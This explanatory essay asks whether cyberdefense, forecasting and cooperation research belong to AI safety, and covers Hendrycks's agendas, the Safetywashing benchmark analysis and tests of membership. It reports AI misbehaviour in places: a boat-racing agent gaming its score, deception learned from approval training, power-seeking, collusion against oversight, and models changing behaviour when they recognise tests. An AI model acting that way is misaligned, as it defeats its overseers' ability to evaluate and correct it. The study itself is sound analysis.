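# Whether cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research should count as AI safety work

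## The three research strands and how they came to be filed under AI safety

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Much of it concerns the AI systems themselves, such as how to make a system do what its designers intend and how to notice when it doesn't. Since 2021, some research agendas have also included three strands of work on the world around those systems: machine learning for cyberdefense, forecasting tools for decision-makers, and research on cooperation among AI systems and people. (In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules.) Together, the three strands are called systemic safety, meaning research that uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where people build and use AI systems.

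Researchers disagree about whether the three strands belong under AI safety. Critics argue that the work is not specific to AI risk, since people would want secure networks, good forecasts and cooperation even if advanced AI posed no danger. They add that industry and governments already fund it, so another grant from the safety field adds little. They also fear that it draws money and people away from the problem of AI systems with unintended goals. Defenders reply that a catastrophe would arise from a whole system of machines, institutions and rivalries, so AI safety includes making the environment around AI systems safer.

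### What each strand does

Two documents set out the strands. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academic machine learning researchers. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) wrote *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]* for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. "PAIS" stands for Pragmatic AI Safety, the series in which this was the fifth post.

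Machine learning for cyberdefense trains models to detect network intruders, recognise malicious programs, or find and repair flaws in code. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the example of SOREL-20M, a very large dataset of Windows program files that Richard Harang and Ethan Rudd released in 2020 so that researchers could train and compare malware detectors. Woodside and Hendrycks limit the strand to work that attackers cannot easily use themselves, so it includes detectors but not programs that probe a network for a way in.

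Researchers in machine forecasting train models to estimate the probability of events in the coming months or years, such as a geopolitical crisis or the course of an epidemic, for leaders who must act before they know the outcome. In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks were building benchmarks, or standard tests, for forecasts of geopolitical events. Such tests can use past events. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one in which a model is given only data from before a pivotal event and has to predict it. A good forecaster must also be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The strand also includes a vaguer proposal for advisory systems that would point out questions a leader had not thought to ask.

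Cooperation research tries to keep AI systems and people out of situations that are bad for everyone and that no party can easily escape. Woodside and Hendrycks suggest, for example, building a reputation system that would let AI agents check how another agent has behaved before dealing with it. They are interested in dispositions, such as a readiness to help strangers and to return help, that would hold up in settings the designers had not foreseen. They leave out ordinary work on communication between people and robots.

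### Alignment research and misaligned goals

Critics mostly want to protect alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The first difficulty is specifying those goals. Wellbeing and good judgment are hard to define and harder to measure, so designers tend to give a system a measurable stand-in, such as clicks, a game score or the approval of human raters. A system that gets very good at increasing the stand-in may do things its designers never wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a program that learned a boat-racing game by trial and error. It earned a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

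That program had misaligned goals, which are aims that an AI system in effect pursues but that its designers or users did not intend. The boat's course is enough to show this, because the definition does not require a view about what a program wants.

The result is harmless in a game, but the worry is about far more capable systems with the same fault. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training a system to win human approval could encourage it to deceive the people who give that approval, even if the system has no malice. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to gather it, and Woodside and Hendrycks warn that power-seeking systems with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. Their examples of alignment research include training models to assert only what they believe to be true and to avoid gaining more power than a task needs.

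All of this work changes the AI system itself, whereas systemic safety, by its own definition, mostly does not. A better malware detector, for example, does not correct an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. Most of the unease about the three strands comes from this difference.

### From "External Safety" to "Systemic Safety"

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the 2021 paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. They presented it as a revised and longer version of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published in 2016. They defined safety research broadly, as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. Under this definition, they divided the field into four parts.

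| Part | Aim of the research | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models that withstand attacks and rare, extreme events | A self-driving car meets a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down |
| Monitoring | Ways to detect misuse, to judge when to trust a model, and to discover what it can do | A particular piece of jewellery makes a face-recognition system open the door to an intruder |
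| Alignment | Models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify | The boat that scores highly without finishing its race |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning against wider dangers in how people handle ML systems | A model that finds insecure code and patches it |

The authors tied each part to one term of an equation for risk, but their plain-language case for the fourth part was that ML systems "do not exist in a vacuum". A system is more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong people, if its surroundings are insecure or politically turbulent. On cybersecurity, they worried that attackers could exploit flaws in ordinary software to take control of an ML system or steal a model that should not spread, and that machine learning could itself make attacks cheaper, faster and open to people without special skills. On decision-making, they observed that nuclear weapons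 were a dependable technology, yet misunderstanding and political tension brought the world to the brink of nuclear war several times during the Cold War.

They called the work on decision-making "speculative" and said that policy and governance would be integral to safe deployment. They said they kept to empirical ML research because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. So the choice of projects partly reflects what ML researchers can do, as well as where the danger lies.

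Cooperation was barely mentioned. The fourth part covered cybersecurity and informed decision-making, and the authors said the list was incomplete. They wrote that auditing tools for regulators could be added one day, and that the use of ML to help facilitate cooperation "may emerge as a research area".

In comments on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, Hendrycks called the fourth part "External Safety" and described it as technical research on the risks that people usually leave to governance. By the final version, of June 2022, the name had become "Systemic Safety", although the phrase "external safety risks" still appears in the discussion of earlier agendas. The old name perhaps made it plainer that the danger lay outside the model.

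In the same month, Woodside and Hendrycks covered much the same ground in a post for a different audience. They explained that many academic readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, which the post was meant to provide. In the post, cooperation became a full member of the group, alongside cyberdefense and "improving epistemics", their term for better forecasting and judgment among political leaders. They considered cooperation the strand of systemic safety most targeted at existential risk from AI, and gave it their highest rating for importance, while the other two got the middle one. Better epistemics, by contrast, "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own", they wrote. All three strands got the highest rating for neglectedness, which measured how few resources they received relative to their size.

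Critics can also cite the post itself. Woodside and Hendrycks open the part on systemic safety by describing it as "using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals". EA is effective altruism, the movement behind the forum, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. In the next sentence they add that the areas are "also useful" for reducing the conditions that contribute to existential risk from AI. Read literally, this means the strands are on the list because they serve the movement's wider aims, and AI safety is a further benefit.

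The reasons given in the forum post are a better guide to what the authors had in mind than its one introductory sentence. For cyberdefense and cooperation, those reasons are largely about AI. Hackers could turn an aligned system into a misaligned one, and cooperating AI systems might together restrain one that was seeking power. The case for forecasting is less closely tied to AI. It draws on the Cuban Missile Crisis and COVID, and of the three strands it best fits the critics' reading of the introductory sentence.

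The grouping settled after 2022. An undated copy of the website of ML Safety, a research community, lists epistemics, cyberdefense and cooperative AI under systemic safety. A short summary by Hendrycks (2023), also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, kept the paper's four parts. By then Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, where he had created a course with the four parts as its main sections. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, one student, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, could not see how better cyberdefense would help align AI with human values, and doubted that systemic safety was a protective barrier in its own right. Woodside, who had helped make the course, replied that some kinds of systemic safety are protective barriers, because they stop attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models.

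### Why Hendrycks wanted a broad agenda

Hendrycks gave his reasons in the same comments for the Alignment Newsletter, starting with the number of researchers needed. The paper listed many problems that would leave ML systems unsafe if unsolved, and he thought solving them all would take "the effort of thousands of researchers". He wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety. The effective altruism community was far too small to supply that many people, so they had to come from mainstream ML.

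Hendrycks believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to match people across most intellectual work, would not draw mainstream researchers to safety work. He wrote that agendas concerned only with AGI "will not scale sufficiently" and were a nonstarter for most academics and many industry researchers. He proposed to attract people with interesting problems and prestige, and to leave aside the philosophical arguments about alignment. The paper follows this plan. It does not use the term AGI and only hints at existential risk, to avoid putting readers off. Hendrycks also argued that a community that would not deal with the risks it could already see would be even harder to persuade to act on unfamiliar ones.

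The argument is plausible, but it is about recruitment and covers the whole agenda, including robustness and monitoring. It supports listing problems that mainstream researchers will want to work on, but it doesn't show that solving any particular one makes an AI catastrophe less likely. A field could attract thousands of people to malware detection and be no closer to a system with the right goals. Much depends on whether the newcomers later move on to harder problems, or at least raise the standing of those who work on them. Hendrycks predicted that a larger community would lower the cost of safety methods and make developers more willing to adopt them.

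He did give separate reasons for the systemic strands, in more guarded terms. He told the newsletter's readers that the cybersecurity section was relevant if they believed that AI governance is valuable and that global turbulence can make terrible outcomes more likely. He added that flaws in traditional software could let outsiders control an ML system, or let powerful models spread, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. He also said that better-informed decisions would mean fewer gut reactions in a crisis. Well-informed reviewers of the draft, he mentioned, had often made opposite suggestions, some dismissing alignment problems that others thought the most critical. He said the authors had tried to include most research directions, which probably explains part of the agenda's breadth.

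### Criticisms in the agenda's own pages

Woodside and Hendrycks's post lists criticisms under each research area, including the three strands. They did not endorse all the criticisms, but included them "mainly for epistemic humility" and so that readers would know some of the opposing arguments.

Under cyberdefense, they included the view that funders should only explore the area before making large commitments, and a warning that the money would do good only if it strongly discouraged work on new means of attack. They also included the broader criticism that securing particular ML models against theft may be necessary, but "better security in general isn't useful".

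The forecasting entry begins with the saying that the essence of intelligence is prediction. If that is right, a better forecaster may just be a more capable model, and the research would speed up general capabilities, meaning a model's broad competence in reasoning, knowledge and problem-solving. Because of this risk, the entry calls the whole area tentative and says that work on it should be discouraged if it appeared to feed into general capabilities. It also cites Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, who argues in *Antifragile* that people who rely on forecasts get a false sense of security and become more exposed to events nobody forecast.

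One objection to cooperation research is that the skills that help AI systems work together for everyone's benefit could also help them collude against people. Cooperation also connects systems more closely, which lets failures spread faster.

Most of these criticisms are about whether the work would succeed or backfire. The remark about security in general is close to the objection that the strands are not specific to AI risk. None of the criticisms printed under the three strands is about whether industry or governments would pay for the work anyway, or what it might take away from alignment research.

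## What it could mean for research to count as AI safety

Arguments about cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research often confuse whether the research is AI safety with whether it deserves additional funding or researchers. People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the other.

### Belonging and priority

Work can belong to AI safety without deserving priority. AI companies, for example, adjust their language models after the main training to get better answers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* calls this iterative alignment. It is alignment research because its purpose is to make a model do what its makers and users want. But the review estimates that it already occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff and that most of the industry funds it. A donor who could afford one more salary might reasonably spend the money on other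 work.

Work can also deserve priority without counting as AI safety. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) mentioned its earlier grants for new ways to eradicate malaria. Someone could believe that such grants do more good per dollar than anything else and still have no reason to call them AI safety.

The objections to systemic safety also divide into those about belonging and those about priority. The objection that the strands are not specific to AI risk is mainly about belonging. The objections that others already fund the work, and that it takes people and money from alignment research, are about priority. If governments already spent enough on cyberdefense, another grant would do little good, but the research would belong to AI safety as much as it did before. Similarly, defenders might show that cyberdefense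 belongs because insecure networks could contribute to an AI catastrophe, without showing that safety donors should fund it.

In practice, the label matters because it affects funding. Where a donor has set money aside for AI safety, a project has to count as AI safety before anyone compares it with other projects. Ren, Basart and colleagues point out in *Safetywashing* (2024) that researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants, and that people tend to assume whatever a well-known safety team publishes is safety research.

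### Four tests of membership

Researchers and funders use at least four tests of what belongs, and the strands do better on some than on others.

Under a subject test, research counts as AI safety if it studies AI systems. Open Philanthropy used a version of this test in its 2025 call for proposals, where a project had to "either study LLMs or have insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The test is easy to apply because a reviewer only has to read the proposal. On its own, it lets in far too much, because an engineer who makes a model more powerful is also studying an AI system. Open Philanthropy therefore also considered purpose. It chose its research areas with misaligned AI in mind and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to that danger.

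The subject test also separates studying AI from using it. A team that trains a malware detector is studying malware with the help of AI, and it would fail the test unless its findings carried over to language models. A team that studies how AI agents bargain with one another would pass. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little human supervision.)

Under a danger test, research counts as AI safety if it addresses dangers that AI causes, whatever its subject. Arb Research's version covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from doing serious "unintended" harm. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a wider version and describes the field as work on the societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models".

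Much of the difference between these two versions comes from the word "unintended". If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal intended the harm, so Arb Research's wording doesn't cover it. The AI Security Institute's wording does, because the risk comes from giving people access to capable models. Whether cyberdefense passes the danger test therefore depends on whether deliberate misuse counts.

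Under a catastrophe test, which is broader still, research counts if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, whatever it studies. This is close to Hendrycks's view in *Systemic Safety*, a section of his 2024 textbook, where he writes that safety research is also about AI systems and "their interaction with the rest of the world". His examples are cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, which progress in AI could make worse. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, gave a similar reason for funding such work in its 2024 notice *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. It said the risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around the models as well as on the models.

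Research can pass the danger test and fail the catastrophe test, or the reverse. Research on stopping people from using AI to make fake nude pictures of real people addresses a danger that AI causes, but would hardly lower the chance of a catastrophe. Research on crisis hotlines between nuclear powers is not about AI, yet it might lower the chance that a dispute over AI ends in war.

Almost anything that makes a society calmer or better organised might lower the chance of catastrophe a little, so the catastrophe test needs a threshold. Setting one requires judging how much good the work does, which is a large part of deciding its priority. A reviewer also cannot apply the test just by reading a proposal, because it requires evidence about the work's effects, and that evidence is thin for most research.

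The strictest of the four is a separability test. Research counts if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe and does more than raise general capabilities. The test is needed because more capable models often do better on safety measures but can also do more damage when misused. Ren and colleagues define AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a looser version, covering research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This wording allows for safety work that also makes a model more useful. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others planned the document, and more than 100 conference participants discussed it.

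Hendrycks led the 2021 paper that made systemic safety part of the field, which is one of the widest definitions of AI safety. He later contributed the idea for *Safetywashing*, which has one of the narrowest. The two definitions are compatible only if systemic safety can make progress that does not simply come from better models.

### How *Safetywashing* tried to measure separability

Ren and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capabilities. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

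They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the rows differ most. The weights form a vector, PC₁, and the capabilities score of model i is

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. For example, a very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

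Next they tested the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, scoring each so that a higher number meant a safer model. For each benchmark they computed the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation is 100% if both rank the models in the same order, −100% if one ranking reverses the other, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

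Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' capabilities. A company could raise those scores just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's term for this is safetywashing.

Three of their results, including one on alignment, bear on the dispute about systemic safety. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers in 80 short conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capabilities. Alignment research, which critics of systemic safety want to protect, therefore did badly on this measure. Ren and colleagues went further and concluded that alignment theory is a poor guide for machine learning research.

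That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. MT-Bench measures whether people would like a model's answers, and a model with misaligned goals could still give answers people like. The paper notes that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The result is a good reason not to use MT-Bench to measure safety, but it is weak evidence about whether research on misaligned goals can be separated from capabilities, because the benchmark was not built to find such goals.

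On a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, where knowing more earned a lower safety score, the correlation between capability and safety score was −86.0%. More capable models tended to know more about how to attack. This supports the worry behind cyberdefense, but the test did not evaluate malware detectors or patching tools.

The third result, which matters for forecasting, concerns two ways to score a model's confidence in its answers to a general-knowledge exam. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Calibration error, which measures calibration alone, had a 20.1% correlation.

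The reason is in the arithmetic. Let c be the model's stated confidence and p(c) the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Then, on average over all its answers,

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always predicts 70% and is right 70% of the time, while another always predicts 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.21 and about 0.05, and since lower is better, the more accurate model scores much better.

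Forecasting research has the same measurement problem, because a better Brier score can reflect better calibration or greater knowledge. Only better calibration is clearly separable from general capabilities. A forecasting project could make a stronger case for passing the separability test if it reported calibration separately, although a leader in a crisis would presumably want accuracy as well.

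None of the benchmarks in the study tested models on catching intruders, predicting world events or cooperating with other agents. So the study offers a method for judging the three strands but did not apply it to them. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good. The benchmark could still be useless for safety.

The authors also somewhat blur the distinction between whether work counts as safety research and whether it should be a priority. They argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, safety researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist. That is sensible advice about where to assign the next researcher, but it is a weaker reason for saying that work on the property was never safety research, since a property can matter a great deal and still improve with scale.

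A topic can also stop counting as AI safety under this test even if researchers keep doing the same work. One older benchmark, whose questions were chosen to fool the language models of its day, may once have measured something other than general performance, but by 2024 its results were almost indistinguishable from it.

The correlations cover models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models' safety scores are harder to trust for another reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, describes models that recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A correlation between benchmark scores is less informative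 if the scores don't reflect how a model behaves in use.

### Where current documents put the three strands

No single classification has become standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chairs, is organised around risks and ways to manage them. The two editions of the Singapore Consensus set out priorities for technical research. Arb Research surveys what researchers are doing, while Open Philanthropy and the AI Security Institute invited grant applications. The institute gave sample topics in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* and named the winners in *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

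| Document | Cyberdefense | Forecasting | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Cyberattacks listed under malicious use; societal resilience listed under risk management | AI capabilities by 2030, under background | No heading |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Information security, under societal resilience | Forecasts about AI, under risk assessment | Norms and institutions for autonomous AI, under societal resilience |
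| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | AI tools for defenders, under societal resilience | Predictions about AI, under risk assessment | Institutions for AI agents, under societal resilience |
| Arb Research | Outside its scope | Not named among the exclusions | Not named among the exclusions |
| Open Philanthropy | Not among its 21 areas | Not among its 21 areas | Not among its 21 areas |
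| AI Security Institute | In scope | Scenarios and stress tests for AI risks in scope | In scope |

The word "systemic" is a poor guide to which research counts as AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses jobs and human autonomy in its chapters on systemic risks, but classifies cyberattacks under malicious use. The AI Security Institute uses "systemic AI safety" for work ranging from wearable devices to the training of union workers, much of which involves no machine learning research.

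Arb Research and Open Philanthropy, which critics could cite, were mostly setting the limits of particular projects. Arb Research says it does not cover security or resilience "at all", and it specifically excludes automated cybersecurity, but it describes the work it leaves out as relevant. Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas were mainly about finding, understanding and preventing bad behaviour in language models. The closest to cooperation research was testing whether misaligned AIs could collude against human oversight. The funder said its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, was not a ranking of what mattered most, and sat alongside a separate call on AI governance.

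Open Philanthropy also marked priorities within the list, with a star beside its favourite topics and a dagger beside those for which it set a high bar. One of the topics with a dagger was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such work is clearly AI safety research, but the funder wanted fewer applications for it.

The AI Security Institute drew almost the opposite boundary for its systemic grants. In its misinformation example, research on training a model to make more factual statements was out of scope because it focuses on the model, while research on helping people trust legitimate digital content was in scope. The first project could meet Open Philanthropy's requirement to study language models, and the second probably could not. But the institute presented these grants as a complement to its other work, which includes testing models for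 dangerous capabilities, and did not claim that work on models falls outside AI safety.

Of the three fields, cyberdefense has moved furthest toward being counted as AI safety. The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered societal resilience in a short final part of its chapter on controlling AI systems, which included research to strengthen information security against AI-enabled attacks. A year later, the Consensus made resilience one of its four main parts, beside risk assessment, development and control. It explained that growing numbers of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It called for AI tools that favour defenders and for faster ways to patch vulnerabilities, including those in critical infrastructure.

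This is good evidence that a broad group of researchers now accepts cyberdefense as technical AI safety research. But the case for the change rests largely on people misusing AI, so critics who think the field should focus on misaligned goals could accept every fact in it and still want a narrower category.

Classifications of forecasting can mislead because the word covers two kinds of research. The 2025 Singapore Consensus has a section on the first kind, which uses trends and usage data to predict how capable AI systems will become and what effects they will have. The AI Security Institute likewise invited work on simulations and stress tests, drawing on climate science and epidemiology, to monitor risks from AI. The second kind, the forecasting strand of systemic safety, uses AI to predict other things, such as a geopolitical crisis. The first kind easily passes the danger test, but that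 does not show that the second kind passes too.

There is less support for the strand as Hendrycks conceived it. His own textbook includes it, and so does the *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a listing with a 2025 deadline on an effective altruism website. The listing offered grants for automating research and forecasting, for security technologies, and for safe interaction among multiple agents, which nearly matches all three strands. But it also included neurotechnology to integrate people with artificial general intelligence, which suggests that the funder used the label "AI safety" very loosely.

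Cooperation research has a firmer place in AI safety. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for systems of reputation, mediation and contracts that would give self-interested AI agents reasons to deal honestly with one another. Woodside and Hendrycks proposed a reputation system for AI agents in 2022, when few such agents were in use. The AI Security Institute listed dangers that arise between two agents under "cooperative AI", and at least three of its 20 grants went to the subject. A team at the University of Edinburgh is studying agents in competitive and cooperative games, one at Leeds is studying cooperation among agents in telecom networks, and Yali Du of King's College London is evaluating how groups of agents cooperate. All three projects study AI systems, so they would pass even the subject test.

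Research that was eligible for the same grants was not necessarily selected. The institute had suggested automated threat detection as a topic, but none of the 20 winning titles mentions it, and none mentions forecasting. The projects closest to security deal with AI agents that operate computers and with keeping AI models and data confidential. They mostly concern protecting AI models and the computers that hold them, rather than using AI to defend other systems. The institute received more than 300 applications and did not publish the unsuccessful ones, so the absence of these topics may be due to who applied as much as to what the reviewers preferred.

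The Singapore Consensus shows more agreement about which research belongs in AI safety than about which research should take priority. The 2026 edition reports a high level of agreement about which research matters, but says that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research goals. Excluding a field also does not imply that it is unimportant. Both editions exclude policy research, and the 2026 edition adds that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient" without robust policies.

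## The objection that the work is not specific to AI risk

The first objection to systemic safety, that the three strands are not specific to AI risk, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research address dangers that would exist without advanced AI.
2. Only work specific to AI risk is AI safety.
3. So the three strands are not AI safety.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "specific" means.

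### Particular models and security in general

In a 2022 post, Woodside and Hendrycks give a short version of the objection, which is that particular ML models may need securing but better security in general isn't useful. They don't name anyone who holds this view. In the preceding sentence, they give the reasoning that if nuclear weapons don't pose much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to pose a large one.

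The sentence about war responds to an argument in the post. Woodside and Hendrycks feared that large automated cyberattacks could lead to conflict between great powers, which would give those countries a motive to develop devastating weapons, including AI weapons. Expecting humanity to survive a nuclear war doesn't answer this argument, because the danger is the weapons the rivals might build. Still, there are many steps between a better virus scanner and fewer AI weapons, and it is reasonable to doubt some of them.

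The remark about particular models separates two kinds of work. Security of AI protects AI models and the computers that hold them from theft and tampering, while AI for security uses AI to protect computer systems of any kind. A project can be both, such as when an AI company trains a program to spot intruders on the network where it keeps its models.

The term "AI security" blurs this distinction because people use it for different kinds of work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used it for research that helps models cope with adversaries. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for protecting models, improving defensive tools with AI, and containing AI agents that might turn malicious, among other things. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), the founder of an Australian AI security company remarks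 that people who now discuss AI security often don't mean what earlier researchers meant by it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put developing a standard set of terms among the ten most cost-effective things the field could work on.

Even with the broad definition, those experts mostly chose security of AI. Nine of the ten priorities they rated most important concern AI systems, AI agents or the companies that build them. The other is research on generating more secure code, partly to limit the harm from unsafe software that AI writes. This isn't surprising, since the agenda is mainly about the most advanced AI. Several of its authors also work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, as the paper discloses.

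Two other sources come closer to the critic's position. *AI security*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes conventional cybersecurity work with AI tools as "still useful, but not our focus". In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver recommends problems such as keeping models confidential and safely using AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Chaver works for the funder Coefficient Giving but was giving a personal opinion. Both sources advise people on where to work, so they are judging what to prioritise rather than what counts as AI safety work.

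*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws a different boundary, assigning unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. That division would exclude even the protection of models from safety work, because stealing a model is a deliberate attack, even though it is specific to AI. A critic who wants to count model protection as safety work but exclude general cyberdefense therefore needs a different reason.

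### Three meanings of "specific"

Work can be specific to AI risk in three ways. The danger it addresses can come from AI. Its method can be one that works only on AI systems, such as tracing the computations inside a neural network. Or its only benefit can be that it reduces AI risk.

The second premise is hard to believe if "specific" refers to method. Encryption and access controls protect both bank records and AI models, so the premise would imply that a laboratory using them to keep a dangerous model from thieves is not doing AI safety work. Even the critic in the 2022 post accepts that such protection may be necessary.

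The objection is no more plausible if "specific" means that the work must benefit only AI safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika list protective clothing for workers as one way to reduce the risk from a leak at a chemical plant. The clothing would also help in other accidents, but it is still a chemical safety measure. Much research on AI systems has side benefits too, because a model that fails less often is a better product.

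The premise is much more plausible if "specific" refers to the source of the harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similar definition, in which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They say this aim is what philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power has in common with engineering work on detecting unusual inputs. They argue that a looser definition would bring in projects without this aim, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field.

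The objection is a good reason to require some connection to AI, but not to define the field narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to include research on bias, privacy and misinformation, and they accept that one project can belong to several disciplines. A cybersecurity project could therefore also belong to AI safety.

Their definition depends on what a project aims at, so it has much the same weakness as the one they criticize. They complain that when safety means preventing future catastrophes, two teams can run similar experiments and only the one that mentions future systems gets the label. Under their own definition, two teams could build the same malware detector, one to stop criminals and the other to stop criminals who use AI, and only the second would be doing AI safety research.

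The first premise is also about the source of the dangers, since it says they would exist without advanced AI. The argument works only if this is true of the dangers that each cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation project addresses. Many of the methods and benefits are general, but this does not show that the dangers would exist without advanced AI.

### If AI progress stopped today

One way to check whether a project is specific to AI risk is to ask if it would still be worth doing were AI progress to stop permanently today, with people still using existing models. If not, the project was mainly about dangers from advancing AI. This test gives quite different results for six projects, two each from cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research.

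The first is a system that detects intruders on the network where an AI company stores its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. Gekker and colleagues write that weights now represent billions of dollars of research and that many people expect them to bring geopolitical advantage. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five increasing levels of protection. If progress stopped, the company would still guard its property, and a thief could still misuse an existing model. But the most expensive protection would be harder to justify, because much of the reason for it is that later models will be more dangerous and more tempting to steal. The remaining safety case would still be about AI, since the feared harm comes from the stolen model.

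The case for building a malware detector for hospitals would be almost as strong without any risk from advanced AI. In 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment, caused disruption around the world. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korea's aims, the design of computer systems in Britain's National Health Service, and the growth of Bitcoin as contributing factors. None of these depended on advanced AI, and hospitals would need protection from the next such program even if no one trained another AI model.

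Geopolitical forecasts for a head of government would still be useful if AI development halted. They could have helped leaders during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they could help a government facing a border dispute now. Woodside and Hendrycks do give one reason that depends on AI. A developer might rush to deploy a system because it overestimates its rivals' progress, and better forecasts could correct the mistake.

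That reason better supports forecasts of AI progress itself. Suppose a team trains a model to predict what AI systems will be able to do in two years, so that a government can prepare. If progress stopped, the answer would be whatever they can do now. People might still want to know how quickly existing systems will spread through the economy, but most of the project would lose its purpose.

Another example is an assistant that helps diplomats draft treaties by suggesting wording that several governments could accept. States would still have to agree on fishing rights, borders and weapons after a halt, so the general case for the assistant would remain. The case would be much weaker if the assistant had been built only for a treaty to limit the training of more powerful AI, because there would be no further training to limit. The assistant could also be dangerous itself. *Cooperation, Conflict,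 and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that catastrophic failures to cooperate could occur among people who rely on narrow but powerful AI tools. Research on whether drafting assistants push negotiators towards deadlock would therefore address a danger from AI, even if the treaty concerned only fishing rights.

The last project is a set of bargaining rules for AI agents, such as what they may threaten and how they can make promises that others will trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that economists, biologists and political theorists have long studied cooperation, but expects transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) to bring unprecedented challenges. After a halt, companies would still want rules for the agents that buy and sell on their behalf. But the main reason to treat the project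 as protection against catastrophe is the risk of a ruinous conflict between agents far more capable than today's, and that risk would be much lower.

| Project | Strand | What remains of the case if progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a laboratory's model weights | Cyberdefense | Protection of existing models; less reason for the most expensive measures |
| Malware detector for hospitals | Cyberdefense | Almost all of it |
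| Geopolitical forecasts for a head of government | Forecasting | Almost all of it |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Forecasting | Very little |
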